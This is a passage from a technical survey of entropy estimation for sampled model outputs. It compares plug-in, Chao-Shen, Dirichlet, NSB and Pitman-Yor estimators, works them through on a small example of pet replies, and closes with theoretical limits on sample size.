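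A sample with 90 singletons and five doubletons could easily come from either model. The Chao-Shen estimate for it is 6.87 nats, which is accurate for the first model and 3.5 nats too low for the second. The weights amount to assuming that unseen outputs are about as probable as the singletons after shrinking, which is true only of the first model. If the second model spread its rarer half over a billion outputs, its effective number of outputs would rise to a million and the sample would look the same.

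The counts do set a lower limit on the number of unseen outputs. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain the standard one, which for a sample of single draws is

(n − 1)/n × f₁²/(2f₂).

This lower limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The expected number of unseen outputs times the expected number of doubletons is at least a fixed multiple of the square of the expected number of singletons, with equality when all outputs have the same probability. For the sample with 90 singletons and five doubletons, the limit is about 800 unseen outputs. The first model has about 900 and the second about a million. There is no corresponding upper limit, because splitting a very rare output into a thousand rarer ones hardly changes what a sample is likely to contain.

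When ten sampled answers are all different, the entropy estimate depends almost entirely on the method. The plug-in estimate is 2.30 nats, equivalent to ten equally likely answers. The hybrid estimate is 3.54 nats, or 34 effective answers, if the entailment graph also counts ten meanings. SENECA gives 4.12 nats, or about 60 effective answers, if v is 25, and the patched Chao-Shen formula gives about 120 effective answers. All four methods use the same counts and differ only in their assumptions about unseen answers. Bayesian methods make this assumption explicit in a prior.

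## Bayesian estimates and the assumptions built into the prior

A Bayesian estimate of entropy begins with a *prior*, which gives every possible output distribution a probability before the researcher looks at the sample. The prior covers unseen outputs, so the method needs no separate correction for them. But even a prior that looks neutral can influence the result more than the sample does.

### From a prior to an estimate

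Suppose a model has S possible answers. The prior covers every way of dividing probability among them. The researcher multiplies the prior probability of each candidate distribution by the chance that it would produce the observed counts, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. The Bayesian estimate is the average of the candidates' entropies, weighted by the posterior. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013) note in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* that this average is the best estimate in the least-squares sense if the prior expresses the researcher's real uncertainty. The standard deviation of the entropies under the posterior serves as an error bar.

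The usual choice is a *Dirichlet prior*, whose density is proportional to Π pᵢ^(a−1). With a = 1, all distributions on the S classes are equally likely. Smaller values of a favour distributions in which a few classes have most of the probability, and larger values favour nearly uniform ones.

Updating this prior is easy. The probability of the counts is proportional to Π pᵢ^nᵢ, so multiplying it by the prior only adds the exponents. The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with nᵢ + a in place of a. The prior therefore acts like a extra draws of every class, known as *pseudo-counts*. The posterior average of the entropy is

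E[H | counts] = ψ(n + Sa + 1) − Σ [(nᵢ + a)/(n + Sa)] ψ(nᵢ + a + 1),

where the sum includes the unseen classes and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Dirichlet prior of this kind for the meanings of a language model's answers.

With one pseudo-count per class, the formula needs only the sums h(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m:

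E[H | counts] = h(n + S) − Σ [(nᵢ + 1)/(n + S)] h(nᵢ + 1).

If there are ten possible pets, the counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 become 7, 3, 2 and 2, and the six unseen pets get one each, for a total of 20. The first term, h(20), is 3.60. The sum is 1.78. The cat contributes 0.91 of this, the goldfish 0.28, the hamster and canary 0.15 each, and each unseen pet 0.05. Subtracting the sum from the first term gives an estimate of 1.82 nats, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.17. The true entropy is 1.69 nats.

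Some researchers instead average the probabilities and then compute the entropy of the result. For the pets, this gives 2.01 nats. This estimate is always at least as high as the average entropy, because of the same inequality that makes the plug-in estimate too low.

### When the prior fixes the answer

The estimate of 1.82 nats is based on the assumption that there are ten possible pets, a number the researcher cannot learn from the replies. If the researcher allows for 1,000 pets and changes nothing else, the estimate becomes 6.48 nats, or about 650 effective pets, even though six of the ten replies suggested a cat. The posterior standard deviation is only 0.017 nats because it does not include uncertainty about the number of possible pets.

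The ten replies had almost no effect on this estimate because 1,000 of the 1,010 counts in the calculation are pseudo-counts. The average entropy was 6.485 nats under the prior alone and 6.480 after the replies were included.

A prior can make all distributions equally likely and still assume a narrow range of entropies. With 1,000 classes, nearly every distribution drawn from such a prior has almost the same entropy, because entropy is a sum over classes and the high and low terms largely cancel. Similarly, nearly every run of 1,000 coin tosses comes out close to half heads.

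Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2001) showed in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited* that, across the whole Dirichlet family, choosing a nearly determines the entropy before any data are seen. They drew typical distributions on 1,000 classes, for which the maximum entropy is 9.97 bits. The entropy was 1.05 bits with a = 0.0007, 5.16 bits with a = 0.02, and 9.35 bits with a = 1. They also calculated that the standard deviation of the entropy under each prior is at most about 0.61 bits, with the maximum occurring when a is close to 1/S, where S is the number of classes.

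They then sampled from the 5.16-bit distribution and estimated its entropy using a = 0.001, 0.02 and 1. The two priors that did not match the distribution gave wrong answers with very small error bars. With only a few draws, for example, the estimate for a = 1 stays near its starting point of about 9.35 bits, roughly four bits too high. Correcting this error takes a large sample, because the draws have to outweigh 1,000 pseudo-counts.

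Statisticians have proposed several standard values of a. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, list one, one half and 1/S among the common ones, and note that there is no general agreement about which is best. On the pet sample they give very different results:

| Pseudo-count per class | Estimate with 10 possible pets (nats) | Estimate with 1,000 possible pets (nats) |
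|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 6.48 |
| 1/2 | 1.57 | 6.17 |
| 1/S | 1.14 | 1.23 |

The last row hardly changes because the pseudo-counts add up to one however many classes there are. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, recommend roughly this value, 1/S per class, for estimating the class probabilities. In their example, there are 1,000 classes and three draws, two in one class and one in another. With half a pseudo-count per class, those two classes together get a posterior probability of only 0.008, although they contain all the data. With 1/S, they get about 0.5 and 0.25.

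A prior that gives sensible probabilities can still be a poor choice for estimating entropy. When there are many classes, the 1/S prior has an average entropy of about 1 nat and pulls the estimate towards it. For example, in a sample of 100 draws from 1,000 equally likely outputs, suppose 90 outputs appear once and five appear twice. The 1/S prior gives an estimate of 4.16 nats, which is even lower than the plug-in estimate of 4.54 and far below the true value of 6.91. Berger and colleagues point out that, in general, the right "objective" prior depends on the quantity being estimated.

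Jiao and colleagues proved that, for any fixed pseudo-count a, keeping the worst-case error small requires many more draws than classes, as it does for the plug-in estimate. A fixed prior can still do very well when it suits the distribution. Hausser and Strimmer compared nine methods on simulated distributions with 1,000 classes. Pseudo-counts of 1/2 and 1 worked very well, even in small samples, when the probabilities came from the a = 1 prior, but failed completely when a few classes had nearly all the probability.

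### Mixing the priors

Each value of a gives a Dirichlet prior under which the entropy is nearly fixed. Nemenman and colleagues therefore mixed the priors for all values of a, weighting them so that the mixture covers the range of entropies from zero to ln S evenly. The *NSB estimator* uses this mixture as its prior.

Giving every value of a the same weight would not achieve this, because the average entropy rises quickly when a is small and then levels off near its maximum. The NSB prior instead weights each a by the rate at which the average entropy is rising there:

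w(a) ∝ Sψ′(Sa + 1) − ψ′(a + 1),

where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. Equal intervals of average entropy then get equal prior weight.

The sample next changes these weights. For each a, the method calculates the probability of the observed counts under that prior, known as the *evidence*:

p(counts | a) ∝ [Γ(Sa)/Γ(n + Sa)] Π [Γ(nᵢ + a)/Γ(a)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The NSB estimate is the average of the Dirichlet estimates E[H | counts, a], each weighted by w(a) times the evidence. Only one numerical integral over a is difficult enough to need a computer, since all the other steps have exact formulas.

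The choice among the values of a depends mostly on coincidences, which are repeated outputs in the sample. Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck explain the idea with birthdays in *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*. A group of about 23 people is reasonably likely to include two with the same birthday, so someone who did not know the length of the year could estimate it by counting shared birthdays in groups. Similarly, frequent repeats in a small sample suggest that a few outputs have much of the probability.

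With 1,000 possible pets and a = 1, any two replies match with probability 2/1,001, so the 45 pairs among ten replies should contain about 0.09 matches. The sample has 16, of which 15 are pairs of cats. The evidence is highest near a = 0.002, where it is about 35 billion times its value at a = 1. The NSB method therefore gives almost no weight to the prior that produced the estimate of 6.48 nats.

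The NSB estimate for the pets is 1.40 nats if we assume ten possible pets and 1.56 if we assume 1,000. The posterior standard deviations are about 0.3 and 0.45 nats, so both error bars include the true value of 1.69. The fixed prior with a = 1 gave a closer estimate when the assumed number of pets was correct, but its estimate was nearly 5 nats too high when the assumed number was 1,000.

*Coincidences and Estimation of Entropies of Random Variables with Large Cardinalities* (2011) analyses the method mathematically for large numbers of classes. To a first approximation, the best value of a depends only on the sample size and the number of coincidences, n − K, regardless of whether they fall in one class or many. Classes drawn only once add little information, since they may be common or rare. When there are many coincidences but they are still a small share of the draws, the posterior standard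 deviation is about 1/√(n − K) nats. Twenty-five coincidences would give a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, or an uncertainty of about 20% in the effective number of outputs.

Without coincidences, the evidence rises with a and then levels off without peaking, so the sample rules out low entropies but not high ones. For a sample of ten different answers, the NSB estimate is about 5.6 nats if the researcher assumes 1,000 possible answers and about 9.3 nats if they assume a million. The estimate then depends mostly on the assumed number of possible answers, as it did with a fixed prior, though NSB at least gives a wide error bar.

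### How well the method did in its first tests

Nemenman and colleagues tested the estimator on samples of 10 to 10,000 draws. They began with the three distributions on 1,000 classes described above, which are typical of Dirichlet priors. The relative error fell to about 10% with 30 draws. The estimator had almost no bias, and its error bars were about the right size. The plug-in estimate, its Miller-Madow correction and the fixed priors had errors too large to fit on the same graphs until the sample exceeded 100 draws.

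A 10% error in entropy can be a large error in diversity. For the distribution with 9.35 bits of entropy, a 10% error is about 0.94 bits, which nearly doubles or halves the effective number of outputs. For the distribution with 1.05 bits, the same percentage error changes the effective number by less than 8%.

These distributions also suit the method unusually well. As Wolpert and DeDeo (2013), in *Estimating Functions of Distributions Defined over Spaces of Unknown Size*, point out, no estimator can beat a Bayesian one on average when the test distributions come from its own prior, so a fair comparison needs distributions from elsewhere. Nemenman and colleagues tried three:

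| Test distribution | True entropy (bits) | Best-fitting a as the sample grew |
|---|---|---|
| The 5.16-bit distribution plus 1,000 impossible classes | 5.16 | Stayed between 0.017 and 0.024 |
| Zipf's law, with probability proportional to 1/rank | 7.49 | Rose from 0.086 at 100 draws to 0.489 at 10,000 |
| A distribution that falls to zero after about 34 classes | 4.68 | Fell from 0.017 at 10 draws to 0.0045 at 10,000 |

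The estimates were almost as good as before, even when half of the classes had zero probability. The main exception was the estimates for Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in many languages. Between 100 and 1,000 draws, those estimates were about two standard deviations from the true value.

The last column can be used to check the prior. If a distribution is typical of some Dirichlet prior, the best-fitting a should settle as the sample grows. A steady drift means no single value fits both the common classes and the rarer ones that appear later. But the check needs a fairly large sample. With ten draws from the Zipf distribution, the best-fitting a was about 191, which describes 1,000 almost equally likely classes.

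Hausser and Strimmer's comparison, which also included a Zipf-like distribution, supports the favourable results. The NSB estimator, the Chao-Shen estimator and their own method had small errors in all four scenarios at every sample size, and were practically equivalent for estimating entropy. Their method uses a simple formula to choose the total number of pseudo-counts from the data, and it ran about 1,000 times faster than NSB.

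### What the flat prior still assumes

Nemenman and colleagues argue that 30 draws from 1,000 classes can be informative because they are estimating only one number that summarises the distribution, not the whole distribution. The birthday example supports them, since a few repeated draws can be enough to estimate roughly how many equally likely outcomes there are, long before all of them have appeared.

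But that single number can still depend on outputs that the sample gives little information about. The previous section's two models, one with 1,000 equally likely outputs and one with a million rare ones, give similar samples, although their entropies are 6.91 and 10.36 nats. For a sample with 90 outputs seen once and five seen twice, and with the correct number of classes for each model, the NSB estimate is about 6.7 nats for the first and 7.5 for the second. The second estimate is nearly 3 nats too low, or about six times its posterior standard deviation.

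The error comes from the shape of the distributions in the mixture. The value of a inferred from the coincidences also determines how quickly the probabilities of the rare classes fall. *Coincidences and Estimation of Entropies of Random Variables with Large Cardinalities* warns against trusting the method when the real tail is much longer than a Dirichlet prior allows. According to *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, a long tail can make the estimate far too low, though still higher than the plug-in estimate, while a short tail usually makes it only slightly too high. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (Hernández, Roman and Nemenman, 2022) points out more generally that every prior implies a model of the tail, even if the researcher doesn't state it.

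A flat prior on entropy is also a substantive assumption. With 1,000 possible answers, it makes an entropy between 0 and 1 nat (effectively 1 to 2.7 answers) about as likely as one between 5 and 6 nats (effectively about 150 to 400 answers). A researcher who knows that a model nearly always gives the same answer to simple factual questions has good reason to use a different prior.

Wolpert and DeDeo object that the NSB prior changes with the number of classes and with the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Mutual information, for instance, can be written as a combination of three entropies or as an equivalent single formula. The NSB method can give these two forms different values because it uses a different prior for each entropy. It is also unclear whether the prior should be flat in the mutual information or in one of the entropies. Wolpert and DeDeo conclude that there is no "one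 true prior" and that researchers should choose one to match what they know about the system.

The same difficulty arises with a language model when the researcher chooses whether to count strings or meanings as outcomes. Suppose there are ten meanings, each with 100 possible wordings. A uniform prior over strings, with one pseudo-count per string, gives each meaning 100 pseudo-counts, because pseudo-counts add up when classes are merged. If the ten pet replies are grouped by meaning, this prior gives an entropy estimate of 2.30 nats, almost the maximum for ten meanings. A uniform prior over meanings, with one pseudo-count per meaning, gives 1.82 nats.

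The NSB method also requires the number of possible classes, which researchers rarely know for free text. *Coincidences and Estimation of Entropies of Random Variables with Large Cardinalities* advises choosing a number that is too high rather than too low. Other priors do not require this number.

Reporting more than one estimate can show how much the prior matters. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels, where some items have only three labels each. It gives each main result as a range from the plug-in estimate up to the NSB estimate. Such a range helps compare assumptions, but the true entropy can lie outside it. For the pets, with the correct number of classes, the range is 1.09 to 1.40 nats and the true entropy is 1.69. For the model with a million rare outputs, the range is 4.5 to 7.5 nats and the true entropy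 is 10.36.

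## Modelling a long tail with an unknown number of outputs

The NSB estimator requires the number of possible classes. That number is obvious for a multiple-choice question, but nobody can list everything a model might write in reply to an open question. The number of distinct words in a text also keeps growing, roughly as a power of the text's length, a regularity known as Heaps' law. With an exponent of 0.68, as in one simulation in *Long-Range Correlation Underlying Childhood Language and Generative Models* (2017), ten times as much text contains nearly five times as many distinct words. A list of words that was long enough for one sample will therefore probably be too short for a larger one.

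Assuming a very large number of classes helps with the unknown number of outputs, but a Dirichlet prior still makes the probabilities of rare classes fall quickly, while word frequencies fall slowly. The *Pitman-Yor process* is a prior over distributions with infinitely many classes, and it allows slowly falling tails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) gives similar reasons for using it, namely that the data determine the model's complexity and that the process naturally produces power laws like those of word frequencies.

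### Breaking a stick

The total probability is like a stick of length one. The length of the first piece broken off is the probability of the first class. A piece broken off the remainder gives the probability of the second class, and the process continues forever. Although there are infinitely many pieces, their lengths add up to one.

In a Pitman-Yor process, the fraction of the remaining stick that the i-th break removes is random. It follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between zero and one:

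βᵢ ~ Beta(1 − d, α + id).

On average this fraction is (1 − d)/(1 + α + (i − 1)d), where α is the *concentration* and d is the *discount*, with 0 ≤ d < 1. When d = 0, the process is the *Dirichlet process*. A Dirichlet prior also approaches the Dirichlet process as the number of classes S grows and the pseudo-count a shrinks, with their product fixed at α.

With α = 1 and d = 0, each break removes half of the remaining stick on average. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the breaks remove on average a quarter, then a fifth, then a sixth of what remains, and so on, so the stick shrinks much more slowly.

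| Average share of the stick (α = 1) | d = 0 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second piece | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Left after 10 breaks | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| Left after 100 breaks | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.03 |

The concentration α mainly affects the probabilities of the most common classes. With α = 9 and d = 0, each break removes only a tenth of what remains on average, so these probabilities are more nearly equal. The discount d controls how quickly the probabilities fall in the tail. With d = 0 the sorted probabilities fall exponentially, and with d above zero the k-th largest is roughly proportional to k^(−1/d), which is 1/k² for d = 0.5.

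Archer and colleagues give the average entropy under this prior as ψ(α + 1) − ψ(1 − d), where ψ is the digamma function. With d = 0, the average is 1 nat for α = 1, 2.9 for α = 10 and 5.2 for α = 100. A discount of d = 0.5 adds 1.4 nats to each average, which quadruples the effective number of outcomes, and a discount of 0.9 adds 9.8 nats.

### From ten replies to an estimate

After n draws in K distinct classes, the posterior assigns nᵢ − d counts to each observed class and α + Kd to all the unseen classes together, out of a total of n + α. This moves d of a count from each observed class to the tail. A new Pitman-Yor process, with the same discount and a concentration of α + Kd, divides the tail's share among infinitely many unseen classes.

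The tail's share is also the probability that the next draw belongs to a new class. If the discount d is above zero, this probability is higher when the sample already contains many classes. A positive discount also makes the number of classes grow roughly as the d-th power of the number of draws, which is why *Long-Range Correlation Underlying Childhood Language and Generative Models* finds that the discount nearly equals the exponent in Heaps' law when the concentration is small.

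For the ten pet suggestions and α = 1, the posterior average probabilities are:

| Pet | Count | d = 0 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Goldfish | 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Hamster | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Canary | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| All unseen pets | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Archer and colleagues also derived an exact formula for the posterior average of the entropy:

E[H | counts, d, α] = ψ(n + α + 1) − [(α + Kd)/(n + α)] ψ(1 − d) − [1/(n + α)] Σ (nᵢ − d) ψ(nᵢ − d + 1),

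where the sum includes only the observed classes. With d = 0 the three terms are 2.44, +0.05 and −1.27, which give 1.23 nats. This matches the earlier estimate from a Dirichlet prior with 1,000 possible pets and a pseudo-count of 1/1,000 each, since that prior is already close to a Dirichlet process with α = 1. With d = 0.5 the terms are 2.44, +0.54 and −1.00, which give 1.98 nats. The effective number of pets is 3.4 in the first case and 7.3 in the second. The true entropy, 1.69 nats, lies between the two.

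Both estimates use the same ten replies and the same concentration, so they differ only because they assume different tails. The larger discount gives unseen pets three times as much probability and spreads it more widely. The average entropy within the tail is 1 nat (2.7 effective pets) with d = 0 and 3.2 nats (25 effective pets) with d = 0.5.

The replies themselves hardly help to choose between the two. The probability of the counts for given parameters is

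p(counts | d, α) ∝ [Γ(1 + α)/Γ(n + α)] Π (α + ld) Π [Γ(nᵢ − d)/Γ(1 − d)],

where the first product runs from l = 1 to K − 1 and the second over the observed classes. With α = 1, the pet counts are only 8% more probable under d = 0 than under d = 0.5.

### Averaging over both parameters

Fixing d and α, like fixing the pseudo-count of a Dirichlet prior, concentrates the prior on a narrow range of entropies. With α = 100 and d = 0, for example, the entropy has a prior mean of 5.19 nats and a standard deviation of only 0.08. Archer and colleagues therefore followed the NSB approach. Their *PYM estimator* (Pitman-Yor mixture) averages the formula above over all values of d and α, weighting each pair by its prior weight times the probability of the observed counts under that pair.

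With two parameters, a flat prior on entropy no longer settles the weights. A high entropy can come from a large concentration, which means many moderately rare classes, or from a large discount, which means a long tail. To separate these, the method replaces d and α with

h = ψ(α + 1) − ψ(1 − d) and γ = [ψ(1) − ψ(1 − d)]/h.

Here h is the average entropy under the prior, and γ is the fraction of h that comes from the discount. At γ = 0 the prior is a Dirichlet process, and at γ = 1 the concentration is zero and the tail is a pure power law. PYM gives every h the same weight, but the researcher must still choose a prior for γ. Archer and colleagues used q(γ) = exp(−10/(1 − γ)) for γ below one because it worked well in their experiments, and they suggested adapting it to the data. Putting more weight near γ = 1 raises the entropy estimate and widens its interval.

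This choice of q strongly favours short tails. The pair α = 1 and d = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 0.58, where q is about a millionth of its value at γ = 0. A small sample can't outweigh this. For the pets, PYM gives about 1.6 nats, close to the 1.56 nats from allowing only d = 0. PYM's estimate is good, since the true value is 1.69 nats, but the ten replies provide little evidence that the tail is short.

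The posterior standard deviation for the pets is about 0.5 nats, so a rough 95% *credible interval*, the range that contains the entropy with 95% posterior probability, is 0.7 to 2.5 nats, or 2 to 12 effective pets. The posterior variance has two parts: the uncertainty about the entropy for each pair of parameters, and the variation in the estimated entropy between pairs. Archer and colleagues describe averaging the variance over the parameters, but taken literally, this leaves out the second part, which is usually larger. In simulations by Hernández and colleagues, uncertainty about d and α accounted for about 80% of the total variance.

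This kind of interval also assumes that the posterior is roughly symmetrical. When the entropy is low, the posterior can be highly skewed and the interval may extend below zero. In such cases, Archer and colleagues recommend using stick-breaking to draw complete distributions from the posterior, then using the spread of their entropies.

### How repeats determine the tail

Hernández and colleagues studied PYM on undersampled data, where the number of draws lies between the square root of the effective number of outcomes and that number itself. They found that in this range PYM's estimate depends almost entirely on the sample size, the plug-in estimate, the number of coincidences and how the coincidences are spread over the classes.

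Suppose two samples of 100 answers each contain 80 distinct answers. In the first sample, 20 answers appear twice and the rest once. In the second, one answer appears 21 times and the rest once. Fitting a Dirichlet process gives the same concentration for both. The PYM estimate has a short tail for the first sample, which looks like draws from a limited set of similarly probable answers. It has a longer tail for the second, because one answer is common but the others never repeat.

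Hernández and colleagues also showed that PYM is approximately the plug-in estimate multiplied by about n/(n + α), plus a term for the tail. This term is largest when coincidences are few and concentrated in a few classes, which is when the tail matters most and the data contain the least information about its shape.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Archer and colleagues compared PYM with several other estimators, averaging the results over ten data sets for each distribution.

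| Test distribution | PYM's performance |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1,000 | Good, though allowing only d = 0 did slightly better |
| Pitman-Yor process, α = 100, d = 0.4 | Good, and better than allowing only d = 0 |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank² or 1/rank^1.5 | Slightly low, but the interval always covered the true value |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank, 1,000 classes | Least biased in small samples, but d = 0 did better in larger ones |
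| 1,000 equally likely classes | Slightly high, while Chao-Shen was almost exact |
| Poisson distribution, effectively 26 classes | Good, as were nearly all the methods |
| Firing patterns of eight retinal cells | Good, as was Chao-Shen |
| Words of *Moby Dick* | Slightly high, and overconfident in larger samples |

The first two rows are weak evidence for PYM, because those distributions come from the family it assumes. The equally likely classes are a harder test, since a uniform distribution has no tail. PYM had a small error there, but the simpler Chao-Shen formula had a smaller one.

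The test on *Moby Dick*, a novel of about 218,000 words, is the closest of these to a language model's output and was also the hardest. PYM and its d = 0 version came closer than the other methods to the entropy estimated from the full text, one from above and the other from below, but their intervals were too narrow. None of the estimators had converged even with the whole novel, so the full-text estimate may itself be wrong.

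The shape of the tail may also have contributed. *Beyond the Chinese Restaurant and Pitman-Yor processes* (2019) describes two power laws in about 300,000 words from the American National Corpus, one for common words and a steeper one for rare words. A Pitman-Yor process has only one tail exponent, so if the common words determine it, the assumed tail falls too slowly and the entropy estimate is too high. Archer and colleagues did not test whether this happened with *Moby Dick*.

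Archer and colleagues proved that PYM is *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true entropy as the sample grows, provided that the number of distinct classes grows more slowly than some power of n below one. This condition covers power-law tails and anything shorter. But the proof holds for almost any prior on d and α, and it works by showing that PYM approaches the plug-in estimate, which is also consistent. As they acknowledge, it therefore gives little reason to prefer PYM, which is meant to do better in small samples.

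### Why the method needs repeated outputs

Because PYM sets no upper limit on entropy, its estimate can be infinite. Archer and colleagues proved that two coincidences are enough to prevent this. For large α, the probability of the counts falls at least as fast as 1/α^(n−K), where n − K is the number of coincidences, while the entropy estimate grows like ln α. The average over α therefore involves the integral of (ln α)/α^(n−K), which is finite if n − K is at least two. With no coincidences, the probability of the counts doesn't fall as α increases, so high entropies can't be ruled out from the sample, as with NSB.

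The proof assumes a bounded prior on d and α, and the exact requirement depends on the prior. PYM's usual prior gives less weight to large concentrations, so a single coincidence is enough to make its estimate finite. A prior that allows only power-law tails (γ = 1), with every h equally likely, can require more. It gives an infinite estimate for the pets, despite their six coincidences, because only two different pets are repeated. A finite estimate may still be inaccurate, because with only one or two coincidences it depends mostly on the prior.

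Long free-form answers almost never repeat word for word. If a model has M equally likely answers, a researcher needs about 2√M draws to expect two coincidences, or 2,000 draws for a million answers. If each answer has twenty tokens and each token adds one nat of entropy, the effective number of answers is about 485 million, and the researcher needs about 44,000 draws. With a hundred such tokens, the researcher needs about 10²² draws. Even a thousand samples of such text will usually all be different, leaving no repeats from which PYM can estimate the entropy.

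Grouping the answers by meaning produces the repeats that PYM needs. The ten pet suggestions might be ten different sentences, with no coincidences as strings but six when the researcher counts only the pet. PYM can then estimate the entropy over pets, but still not over strings, because every wording appeared only once.

### Choosing one tail instead of averaging

Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, propose an alternative that avoids PYM's prior. They object that PYM is unstable when no output appears more than once in the sample, that its numerical integration requires a lot of computation, and that its results can depend heavily on a prior that is hard to choose. Archer and colleagues report that PYM takes about a tenth of a second for 100,000 draws, so the objection about computation matters little for samples of this size.

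The new method keeps the same division between observed classes and a Pitman-Yor tail, but it selects a single pair of parameters. Ideally, this pair would minimise the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, where pᵢ are the true probabilities and qᵢ the model's. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions agree. Since the true probabilities are unknown, Hashino and Tsukuda instead minimise an upper bound on it:

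ln(n + α) − (C₀ + C₁) ln(1 − d) + (C₀/2)(S − K + 1) ln[(α + Kd + 1)/(α + Kd)].

Here C₀ is the missing mass and C₁ is the total probability of the classes seen exactly once. The method estimates C₀ as f₁/n (the Good-Turing estimate), C₁ as (1 − f₁/n)f₁/n, and the number of classes S as n/(1 − f₁/n). The first two terms favour small parameters, and the third favours more room for unseen classes.

For the pets, C₀ is 0.2, C₁ is 0.16 and S is 12.5. The bound is lowest at d = 0 and α = 3.06, which gives an entropy estimate of 1.91 nats, somewhat above the true 1.69. Most of the excess comes from the last step, which computes the entropy of the average probabilities rather than the average entropy. With the same two parameters, the formula from Archer and colleagues gives 1.68 nats.

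Hashino and Tsukuda tested the method on five types of distribution with 5,000 classes, ranging from sparse to nearly uniform and including Zipf's law. They used samples of between 10 and 20,000 draws and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The new estimator had the lowest mean squared error when the sample was very small. It was less accurate at moderate sample sizes, especially for nearly uniform distributions with about as many draws as classes, which they attribute to the bound producing poor parameter values. A model with fixed parameters, d = 0.5 and α = 0, typically had the second-lowest error in the smallest samples and the lowest in moderate and large ones.

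The comparison included the plug-in, Miller-Madow and Chao-Shen estimators, but it left out methods that require numerical integration or a known number of classes. That excluded PYM and NSB, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method improves on PYM. All five types of distribution typically have entropies of about 6 nats or more, which gives an estimator biased towards high values an advantage when there are only ten draws. A fine-tuned model that nearly always gives the same answer has much lower entropy, so it would test the estimators very differently.

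The formula for S also fails when no output repeats in the sample, because f₁/n is then one and the formula divides by zero. The published procedure has no rule for this case, although it would occur in about 99% of samples of ten from the nearly uniform distributions. The method's best results therefore depend partly on an unstated choice about how to handle such samples.

Hashino and Tsukuda also used the new estimator to estimate the entropy of the words in each post in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 online posts. The new estimator and Chao-Shen gave higher values than plug-in and Miller-Madow, which they interpret as better capturing the diversity of the vocabulary. Higher values are plausible, since a short post contains only a small part of its author's vocabulary. But nobody knows the true entropy of these posts, so the higher values could be overestimates.

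## How many samples are enough

Simulations test an entropy estimator only on the distributions that someone chose to simulate. A theorem can cover every distribution, but some theorems guarantee much more than others. An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates approach the true entropy as the number of samples grows without limit. A *rate of convergence* describes how quickly the error shrinks. Neither gives a bound on the error for a researcher who has only fifty sampled answers.

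### Why no estimator is unbiased

No estimator based on n draws can be unbiased for every distribution. The probability of a sample of n draws is a product of n class probabilities, so the estimator's expected value is a polynomial of degree at most n in those probabilities, and entropy is not a polynomial.

With a single draw from a model that has two possible answers, an estimator's expected value is a linear function of the first answer's probability, while the entropy is a concave curve. With more draws, the expected value can be a higher-degree polynomial, which can follow the curve more closely. An output with probability x contributes −x ln x to the entropy, and the slope of this term grows without bound as x approaches zero, while the slope of any polynomial stays finite. Rare outputs therefore make entropy hard to estimate by any method, including those that correct the plug-in estimate.

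Paninski also showed that an estimator that never exceeds the maximum possible entropy, ln S for S classes, must ignore the data and always return ln S if it is never to be too low on average. When the classes are equally likely, the true entropy is ln S, so an estimator that sometimes returns less and never returns more will be too low on average.

Conversely, every polynomial of degree at most n has an unbiased estimator, as Wu and Yang (2016) note in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*.

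### Convergence without a rate

Antos and Kontoyiannis proved that the plug-in estimate converges to the true entropy for every discrete distribution, even one with infinitely many classes. The PYM estimator also converges under the condition given in the previous section. But Antos and Kontoyiannis also proved that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence. For any estimator and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the average error exceeds any given multiple of that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

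The proof divides the outcomes into infinitely many blocks, each much less probable than the one before. Within a block, the probability is either all on one outcome or spread evenly over a huge number of them. Later blocks have tiny probabilities, but they contain so many outcomes that this choice still changes the entropy noticeably. A sample gives no information about a block until a draw lands in it, and any finite sample misses some blocks.

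Guaranteeing how fast the error shrinks with the number of samples, n, requires an assumption about how quickly the probabilities of rarer classes fall. Antos and Kontoyiannis found that if the probability of the i-th most common class falls like 1/i^q, with q between 1 and 2, the plug-in error shrinks like n^(−(q−1)/q). *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* shows that if the probabilities fall at least as fast as 1/i², the typical error shrinks like 1/√n, and that no estimator has a better worst-case rate under this condition.

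| Tail | Draws needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1/i² or faster | 4 times as many |
| 1/i^1.5 | 8 times as many |
| 1/i^1.2 | 64 times as many |
| 1/i^1.1 | About 2,000 times as many |

Word frequencies fall roughly like 1/i over a wide range, so the slow rows are relevant to text.

No number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate if all we know about the entropy is a maximum. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the entropy is known only to be at most h nats, with h above 1, the average error for the worst-case distribution is at least a fixed fraction of h at every sample size.

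A researcher can calculate an error limit from the sample by assuming a known maximum for the average of (−ln p)^α, where p is an output's probability and α is greater than 1. This assumption restricts how much of the entropy can come from extremely improbable outputs. The limit is valid but loose. For 1,000 equally likely outputs and a million draws, it is about 0.9 nats at 95% confidence, even with the exact average and the most favourable α, while the plug-in estimate's actual error is about 0.0005 nats. With 100 draws, the limit is larger than the entropy.

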